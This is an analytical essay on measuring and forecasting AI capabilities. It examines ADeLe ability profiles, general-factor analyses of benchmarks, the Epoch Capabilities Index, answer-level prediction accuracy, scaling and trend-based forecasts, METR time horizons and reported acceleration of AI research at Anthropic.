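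The second component doesn't match the contrast between knowledge and reasoning in the ADeLe profiles. Burnham's method was also poorly suited to finding that contrast. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, the analysis kept only the best score on each benchmark, so it couldn't show what changes when the same model reasons for longer.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for changes over time. Among 19 models tested on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. It still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that release date could predict, so the general component doesn't only reflect newer models being better.

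On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% among four models from the period that began with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. We would expect such a drop if reasoning training changed the shape of profiles, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it.

### Why a large general factor can hide differences in shape

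A general factor accounts for a larger share of the variance when the models' overall levels vary more. Suppose we measure logic and knowledge in two groups of models, and in both groups the gap between a model's logic and its knowledge has a standard deviation of one level. The average of the two abilities has a standard deviation of two levels in the first group, which includes very weak and very strong models, and half a level in the second, whose models are more alike overall.

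The general component then accounts for 94% of the variance in the first group but only 50% in the second, although profiles differ in shape equally in both. Among models with identical averages, it would account for none. The distilled 14B model, LLaMA 405B and GPT-4o have nearly identical averages, with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. A general factor that accounts for 90% of the variance across all models therefore explains almost none of the differences between these three.

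A large general factor also doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Burnham points out that developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them, which would also make benchmark scores rise together. If the abilities were separate, though, scores would stall in any area a developer neglected. Burnham sees slight evidence of this in the Claude models, which Anthropic built to be especially good at agentic coding and which were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

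### Single scores and percentages

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a current example of the single-score approach. In mid-2026 it combined results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its basic formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Similarly, an ADeLe ability level is the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope *a* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% and a model with a capability of 160 should score 88%.

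Because the ECI puts model capability and test difficulty on one scale, it can compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which form a small profile. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at mathematics than expected for its general score. But Epoch AI scales all the scores to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

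Other profiles give a percentage for each area. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses ten areas taken from a theory of human abilities, each worth up to ten points. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, knowledge rose from 8 points to 9, mathematics from 4 to 10, and reasoning from 0 to 7. This resembles the ADeLe finding that reasoning improves more than knowledge does, but GPT-4 had room to gain only two points in knowledge, so the rise would be small even if GPT-5 knew far more.

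Percentages also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, so a model can seem much better at knowledge than at reasoning just because the knowledge test was easier. Zhou and colleagues argue that a percentage can't count as an ability unless the evaluation also accounts for how demanding the questions are.

### Do the factors depend on the models and tests?

The ADeLe team objects that factor analysis can find only abilities on which the models in a sample differ. If every model in a generation can follow a short story and none can plan a route through a building, neither ability will appear as a factor, however much it matters in practice. The factors may change with the next generation of models even if the tests stay the same.

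The choice of tests also affects which abilities appear. The ADeLe team notes that Burnham's benchmarks mostly covered reasoning and mathematics, so other abilities had little chance of appearing. Similarly, the ECI's general set contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate its cybersecurity score.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, provide some support for this objection. They grouped 37 benchmarks by how similarly the benchmarks ranked models. The groups for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters differed from those for models with 10 to 20 billion, though some of the difference could be due to chance. Among the smaller models, two mathematics tests ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.86. Two tests of common sense, SIQA and PIQA, had a correlation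 of only 0.06, so even tests with the same label may not measure the same ability.

ADeLe profiles avoid this problem, because Zhou and colleagues defined the abilities in advance and each model's levels depend only on its own answers.

Defenders of a single score can reply that an ability doesn't help anyone choose between models if all of them have it or none do. Defining 18 scales also doesn't show that models vary in 18 independent ways. The 15 models in the ADeLe comparison range from 10% to 84% accuracy, so a factor analysis of their profiles would probably also find one dominant factor.

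The ADeLe team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but both could be true. If every model were two levels better at verbal comprehension than at spatial reasoning, all the profiles would be jagged in the same way, and one number would still describe every difference between models. The profile would be useful for other decisions, such as whether to trust any of the models with a spatial task.

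### Several abilities that all depend on size

Kearns (2025) suspected that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. For the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which appeared online in 2026, Kearns analysed how 4,395 openly available models performed on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

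In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, a language model has several unobserved abilities. Each ability depends to a different degree on the logarithm of the parameter count, and also includes a remainder that allows two language models of the same size to differ. Each puzzle score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error, as in ordinary factor analysis.

The model also converts each accuracy into log((accuracy − chance) / (1 − accuracy)), where chance is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a puzzle with two options, chance is 0.5, so an accuracy of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25), which is 0. An accuracy of 95% becomes log(0.45/0.05), or about 2.2. The conversion removes the effect of guessing and stretches differences near 100%, where accuracy has little room to rise.

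The table shows how much each factor contributes to the variance that all the factors account for together.

| Method | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72% | 16% | At most 12% |
| With converted scores | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| With converted scores and model size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion that disappears once the statistical model includes language model size. But converting the scores was enough to split the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the result. Adding size did improve the statistical model on two measures that balance fit against complexity. However, size explained only 47% of the variation in the original general factor, so that factor reflects more than size.

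This is still a problem for the single-score view. If a reasonable change in how the scores are expressed splits one factor into two large ones, the dominance of a single factor may partly come from treating every percentage point as an equal step.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one kind of puzzle at a time. He fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that puzzle and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. Size alone did worse than structured capabilities on all 19 puzzles, so a model's other results add a good deal of information beyond its size.

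The lead over principal components is much less certain, because it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of it comes from a single kind of puzzle. Both methods used five dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show whether several abilities predict better than one.

These data can't show whether knowledge and reasoning change separately. The puzzles require little specialist knowledge, and the leaderboard that supplied the results scored models on which answer letter they assigned the highest probability. Reasoning models therefore could not write out their chain of thought.

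### Predicting individual answers

A profile should also help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues scored their prediction programs by AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a program predicts chances of success of 0.9 and 0.6 for two questions the model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two it got wrong. The program ranks three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, missing only the pair with 0.6 and 0.7, so its AUROC is 0.75.

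Zhou and colleagues reached 0.84 with all 19 ratings, only 0.01 to 0.03 less with six selected ratings, and 0.73 with a single rating of general difficulty. Several kinds of demand therefore carry information that one difficulty rating misses, but many of the 19 ratings overlap. The ADeLe team says the initial choice of scales is not that important, as long as researchers check how well the scales predict results.

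A better single number might narrow the gap. The general rating is a judgement of how hard a question looks, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from how models perform. If the number of other models that solved a question predicted success as well as all 19 ratings did, the case for using several ratings would be weaker.

Several ratings could predict models' answers much better than one rating, even if the models' profiles differed little in shape. If one model is at level 3 in knowledge and level 2 in logic, and another is at levels 5 and 4, the second is two levels higher in both, so one number describes the whole difference between them. Separate ratings would still help predict each model's answers, because both models find a level-4 logic question harder than a level-4 knowledge question. With a general rating that put both questions at level 4, a model's predicted chance of success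 would be the same on each.

Each program dealt with only one model's answers, so the results would look much the same if all 15 profiles had the same shape and differed only in height. An overall score alone would have an AUROC of 0.5 in this test because it is the same for every question, but that doesn't make it a poor way to compare models.

Measuring what a profile's shape adds to the overall score would require a different experiment. A researcher could train two programs on many models' answers to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Both would use the question's ratings and the model's overall accuracy, but the second would also use the model's 18 ability levels. If the second program made better predictions for models that neither had seen, the improvement would measure what the profile adds.

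## How far can ability profiles inform forecasts?

Ability profiles help predict which new questions an existing model will get right, even on unfamiliar tasks. They are much less useful for models that don't exist yet, because forecasters then have to predict the profile too. Model size is a reasonable guide to how much a future model will know but a poor guide to how well it will reason. Trends over time can be used to forecast both knowledge and reasoning, but only as long as progress continues at the same pace.

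### Two predictions in one forecast

Suppose a developer plans a model ten times larger than its current one and wants to know whether it will answer graduate-level physics questions correctly. The developer first has to predict the new model's profile, for example that its knowledge of the natural sciences will rise from level 4 to level 5. It then has to predict whether a model with that profile would answer a particular question correctly, given the question's demand levels, and even a good method for this second step won't help if the predicted profile is wrong.

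Errors in the predicted profile matter most for questions near the limit of a model's ability. Suppose the developer predicts level 4, but the true level could be half a level higher or lower. On a standard S-shaped curve, the model's chance of answering a level-4 question is anywhere from 38% to 62%, while its chance on a level-1 question is between 92% and 97%. People usually want forecasts about tasks that models can't yet do reliably, where small errors matter most.

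### From a profile to a chance of success

The supplement by Zhou and colleagues includes a formula that predicts success directly from a profile and a question's demand levels. For each of the 18 scales, it takes the model's ability level *a* and the question's demand level *d* and calculates

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

If the two levels are equal, *s* is 0.5. If the ability is two levels above the demand, *s* is 0.88, and if it is two levels below, *s* is 0.12. The formula then combines the 18 values with *g*, the chance of guessing the answer:

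predicted success = ((*s*₁^*r* + *s*₂^*r* + … + *s*₁₈^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19)^(1/*r*)

When *r* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Smaller values of *r* give more weight to the lowest of the 19 numbers, so a model's weakest abilities count for more. Zhou and colleagues tried 1, 0.25 and 0 (the geometric mean), and 0.25 worked best for ranking questions.

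The table applies the formula to two invented models and a multiple-choice question with four options. The question requires a lot of scientific knowledge but little logic. The models have the same average ability, but one is stronger in knowledge and the other in logic.

| | Demand | Knowledgeable model: level | *s* | Reasoning model: level | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.12 |
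| Logical reasoning | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Each of the other 16 scales | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Guessing (*g*) | | | 0.25 | | 0.25 |
| **Predicted success, *r* = 0.25** | | | **0.86** | | **0.82** |

The formula correctly gives the knowledgeable model the higher chance of success, but both predictions look much too high. The reasoning model is two levels short of the knowledge it needs, yet the formula gives it an 82% chance. Seventeen of its 19 numbers are 0.95, and together they outweigh the one shortfall likely to make it fail.

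The formula also treats the impossibility of guessing an answer as a weakness of the model. If the same question were open-ended, with no chance of guessing correctly, the predictions would fall to 73% and 70%. Even for a model with unlimited abilities, the prediction would be only 81%.

These problems affect the predicted probabilities more than the ranking of questions. Across the 15 models, the formula's average AUROC was 0.757, slightly better than the 0.73 of a trained program that used a single rating of general difficulty. But its average calibration error was 0.106, so its predicted chances were typically off by about 11 percentage points. It also worked less well for reasoning models. Its AUROC was 0.73 for the distilled Qwen 14B and 0.82 for LLaMA 405B, although the two models have almost the same accuracy.

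With ratings based instead on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, the same formula reached only 0.70. The formula may also score below 0.757 on new questions, because the ability levels seem to come from the models' answers to the same questions that it then ranked.

### New tasks and new benchmarks

Trained programs predict answers better than the formula because they can learn which demands matter most for a given model. Zhou and colleagues tested each model's program in three ways. The easiest test used new questions from tasks included in the training data, a harder one used whole tasks withheld from training, and the hardest used whole benchmarks withheld from training.

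The table shows the AUROC values reported in Zhou and colleagues' preprint. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Model | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
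| Average of all 15 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The predicted probabilities also remained fairly accurate. The average calibration error was 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

The demand ratings were most useful on unfamiliar questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict success from the text of each question. It matched the demand-based programs on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted, while training a demand-based program took four seconds on a laptop chip.

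A simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words in each question had an average AUROC of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For GPT-4o its AUROC was 0.40, so it ranked a failure above a success more often than the reverse. This is probably because it learned which words went with easy or hard questions in the training benchmarks, and that pattern reversed in the new ones.

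Predictions for reasoning models were much worse on new benchmarks than on new tasks. Their AUROC was lower by 0.05 to 0.11 (just under 0.12 for the distilled 14B model), compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. This seriously limits forecasts, since most leading models now have reasoning training.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall decline to gaps in the training data. Some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, have combinations of demands that rarely appear elsewhere, and ADeLe has too few very hard questions to challenge the strongest models. But a shortage of hard questions doesn't explain why the AUROC fell by 0.12 for the distilled 14B model and by 0.03 for LLaMA 405B, since the two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly.

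A more likely explanation is that different demands cause the two kinds of model to fail. The researchers ranked the ratings by how much they helped to predict each family's answers. Logical reasoning came second for the LLaMA models but wasn't among the top ten for the distilled Qwen models. Someone who learned from LLaMA's mistakes would therefore give too much weight to logic when predicting a reasoning model's answers.

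### A future model has no answers to learn from

These results cover new questions but don't extend to new models. Each program learned from thousands of answers by the model whose success it had to predict. A developer can use such a program to decide whether to trust an existing model with an unfamiliar task, but can't train one for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a single program on the answers of all 15 models, with each answer labeled by model. Its average AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.838, the same as for the separate programs. But the labels covered only those 15 models, so the program couldn't predict the answers of a sixteenth. Replacing each label with the model's ability profile might solve this problem, and the researchers suggest a similar change as future work.

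Until someone tests such a program, the formula is the study's only method that could turn a predicted profile into predicted answers. The relevant figure for a future model is therefore closer to 0.757 than to 0.84, and it doesn't account for error in predicting the profile.

### Predicting abilities from size and computation

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from a few underlying capabilities. As Kearns describes it, the method uses principal component analysis to reduce many models' benchmark scores to a few numbers per model. It then relates those numbers to performance on a new task with a scaling law, the kind of curve researchers normally use to relate performance to model size.

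The capabilities also rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation, so we can predict them for a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family's reasoning score is 2.5 after 10²³ calculations and 3.5 after 10²⁴. We would expect about 4.5 after 10²⁵. Another family with better training data might already score 3.5 after 10²³ calculations, so its curve would be one point higher throughout. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method can make predictions only for new models in families it has already analysed, and only on benchmarks it has already processed.

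Kearns objects that the main component, like the general factor, is mostly a proxy for model size. Principal component analysis also treats all variation in scores as meaningful, including measurement error, so it can fit the original benchmarks closely but predict new ones badly.

Kearns's own method is meant to fix both problems. In its test, the method had to predict higher scores on each puzzle than any in its data for that puzzle, which resembles forecasting. But it also used the same models' scores on the other puzzles, which a forecaster wouldn't have for a future model. The test therefore shows how well abilities transfer between tasks, not how well anyone can predict the abilities themselves.

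A curve of ADeLe levels against model size or computation would keep the same meaning when researchers add new models, whereas the meaning of principal components can change. But the existing size curves cover only five LLaMA models and four distilled Qwen models, which is too few to test the curves as forecasts.

### When the training method changes

A forecast based on size assumes that developers will train future models much as they trained past ones. The LLaMA and distilled Qwen models show how wrong this assumption can be. We got the predictions in the table by joining LLaMA's accuracies with straight lines on a logarithmic size axis.

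| Parameters | Accuracy predicted from LLaMA | Accuracy of distilled Qwen | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 48.4% | 69.8% | 21.4 points |
| 32B | 55.5% | 74.8% | 19.3 points |

Leaving out the parameters that the LLaMA 11B and 90B models use only for images reduces the errors to about 19 and 17 points. If LLaMA kept improving at the rate it did between its two largest models, it would need about 730 billion parameters to match the distilled 14B model and more than 5 trillion to match the distilled 32B model.

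Reasoning training may not have caused the whole gap, because the two families also had different training data. But a forecast based on the LLaMA curve would have been about 20 points too low whether the cause was better data, reasoning training or both.

A forecast based on size would have been more accurate for knowledge than for reasoning. The distilled models know less than the largest LLaMA model, as their size would suggest, although they reason better. In Li's results, models of a given size hardly improved over time at recalling obscure facts, while their scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. A forecast that ignored improvements in training would therefore underestimate those scores by about 24 points after a year.

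Model size may therefore be enough for a rough forecast of knowledge, while a forecast of reasoning also has to account for training. The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning is an obvious factor to add, but researchers have measured its effect mainly in mathematics and code.

### Trends over time

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used release dates instead of size in its 2026 analysis of 21 models, because release dates are public. In each of its ten groups of scales, it kept only the models that scored at least as high as every earlier model, then fitted a straight line to their levels against release date. The lines fit well in every group except attention and scan, and the lab saw no sign of a plateau or a sudden change of pace.

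This approach has an advantage over a size curve because the period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the trend already reflects at least one major change in training. If developers keep finding improvements of similar value, a straight line could give good forecasts without anyone having to predict what they will be.

A trend line fitted to release dates combines the effects of every cause of progress, so it can't show what happens when one of them changes. Suppose logical reasoning rises by one level a year, half of it from growing computation and half from better training. If a shortage of chips stopped the growth in computation, progress would fall to half a level a year, but the line would still predict a full level.

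The method could also make progress look steadier than it is. Only record-setting models count, so the levels can't fall. Each line depends on fewer than 21 points, which makes it hard to tell a straight line from a gentle curve. The newest models matter most for detecting a change of pace, but some of their levels are above 5, where the estimates are least reliable. The lab notes that a straight line can't represent a change of pace.

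A better test would be to fit the lines only to models released before a certain date, then compare the predictions with the levels of later models. If lines fitted to models from 2023 and 2024 predicted the levels of models from 2025, we would have more reason to trust the method for the next few years. The lab doesn't report such a test.

### Comparing future models with people

Forecasts are easier to understand when they compare models with people. A prediction that models will reach level 6 in logical reasoning means little to most readers, but they would understand a prediction that models will reason better than nearly all adults. To make that comparison, we need to know what levels adults reach.

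The Policy Lab compared models with students aged 13 to 14, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. It didn't have a profile for each student, so it invented two students. One solves every question that at least half of the real students solved and fails the rest. The other solves every question that at least 20% of them solved, and represents a student at about the top fifth of the class. The lab then calculated the invented students' profiles in much the same way as for a model.

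By this measure, the best models overtook the stronger student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in every ability the lab could compare, covering seven of its ten groups. The invented student is probably stronger than a real one at the same rank, because even a good student makes mistakes on easy questions and fails some that a fifth of the class can solve. Guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options would give 25% correct answers on average, yet the invented student always solves such a question even if only 20% of students do. These flaws make the comparison harder for the models, so they probably did overtake good students.

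Comparing models with students is less useful for forecasts, because models have already passed the students' level. Predicting when they will match physicists or lawyers requires human results on much harder questions. The models' levels come from ADeLe and the students' from TIMSS, so the comparison also assumes that a level means the same in both.

Romero and colleagues instead had language models estimate how the world's population would do. They prompted the models to consider differences in age, education, health and language, and how much people forget after leaving school.

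In their results, a correct answer is about 680 times rarer at level 5 than at level 1 for knowledge and about a million times rarer for volume, although the levels were intended to make it 10,000 times rarer for both. A forecast that both abilities will rise by one level therefore describes very different gains relative to people.

These estimates depend on how well language models can adjust results from one group of people to fit another. On a set of reasoning tests, the adjustments roughly halved the error from using one group's success rates to predict everyone's. On TIMSS, they seem to have made the predictions worse. One group's unadjusted results correlated with everyone's at about 0.83, while the adjusted predictions correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.7.

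The Policy Lab considered the estimates for the world's population too fragile to use. That seems right for now, at least for forecasts that depend on exact levels. Testing adults and specialists on the same questions would provide a firmer basis than asking language models to guess their results.

### Volume and METR's time horizons

The best-known forecasts of AI progress use task length instead of an ability profile. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take these people an hour has a time horizon of one hour.

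Each level on ADeLe's volume scale is a factor of ten in human time, so we can convert growth in METR's time horizon into volume levels. Romero and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for the horizon. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 23 months, or about half a volume level a year.

The Policy Lab's volume trend is close to a straight line, so the length of the tasks that models can handle has grown roughly exponentially, as it has in METR's data. The lab rightly warns against comparing the actual times, since METR measured how long people took, while GPT-4o estimated the times in ADeLe by reading the questions. If GPT-4o rates a question one level too high, it overestimates the time about tenfold.

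The tasks also differ, because ADeLe's questions need only a written answer, even when a person would take hours to produce it. Only 48 of the 1,030 questions in its dominant slices for volume are at level 5, which begins at about 16 hours. A model that reaches level 5 by answering half of these questions can't necessarily work on a software project for 16 hours.

The ADeLe team argues that a single measure such as the time horizon has limited power to explain or predict success. For example, copying data from 500 forms and proving a difficult theorem might both take a person two days, but they require very different abilities. A time horizon gives the same prediction for both tasks, while a profile can help predict which one a model will fail.

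The time horizon may still be more useful than an ability profile for forecasting how much work AI will be able to do by itself. It is easy to understand, it is based on measurements of how long tasks take people, and it doesn't require predicting 18 separate abilities. A profile would add more to forecasts of which kinds of long tasks will remain difficult.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the investigation, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

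The size of the increase is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

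This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Policy Lab's steady trends. The lab had no data on any Claude model, and a change that began in late 2025 would affect few, if any, of its 21 models. The two studies also measured different things. Mowshowitz reports that the doubling was measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single overall score can't show whether every ability is improving faster or mainly those that matter for coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

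A change of pace could quickly make a straight-line forecast wrong. Suppose a model is at level 5 in some ability and has been rising by one level a year. A straight line predicts level 7 in two years, which means a 50% chance of answering a level-7 question correctly. At twice the pace, the model would reach level 9 and have an 88% chance on the same question, according to the standard curve.

The cause of the faster progress also matters for forecasts. METR tentatively estimates, Lorica reports, that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. If better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, the pace of progress depends partly on the abilities being forecast, and a straight-line forecast leaves out that feedback.

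Faster progress also makes profiles harder to keep up to date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. ADeLe has the same problem because its hardest questions are too easy for some models. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the current top level into levels 5 to 10. This would require new questions as well as new ratings.

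### Tools, agents and images

ADeLe's profiles measure models without tools, but most uses of AI now involve more than answering a written question. In the worked example, the reasoning model had a 12% chance of success on the knowledge scale because it was two levels short. If it could search the web, that estimate would no longer be very useful.

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running code or operating a computer. The formula treats a task as one question with fixed demands, but an agent's own actions can change what the task requires. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, recovering it may be harder than anything in the original task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ADeLe has few questions that require interacting or adapting decisions along the way, and suggest adding new scales for other kinds of system.

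The profiles also don't measure how well models perceive images. *Humanity's First Exam* found that strong models still make many mistakes on visual questions that people find easy, so a high level on ADeLe's text-based spatial scale is weak evidence that a model can read a diagram or guide a robot. A forecast for those uses needs a separate measure of image perception.

### How reliable a future model will be

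A model's ability level is the question difficulty at which it fails half the time, which is too often for most practical uses. On the standard curve in Zhou and colleagues' formula, a model reaches 95% success only on questions about 2.9 levels below its ability level. A model at level 5, the level of graduate study on the knowledge scales, would therefore be 95% reliable only up to about level 2. Someone who hears that models have reached level 5 could easily overestimate how reliably they answer graduate-level questions.

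The distance between the level where a model succeeds half the time and the level where it is 95% reliable depends on how steep its characteristic curve is. If success fell twice as fast with each level, the model would be 95% reliable up to about level 3.5. Zhou and colleagues estimate the steepness when they fit each curve but don't include it in the profile. Forecasting both the ability level and the steepness would show when models will first succeed half the time at a particular use and when they will become reliable enough for it.

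Even the whole curve doesn't show whether a model's failures are predictable. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions at level 4 correctly. The first always solves the same 80% and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of solving each question on any attempt. Taking the majority answer from five attempts would raise the second model's score to about 94% but leave the first's at 80%. A single-attempt profile can't distinguish the two models, because that requires several attempts at each question.
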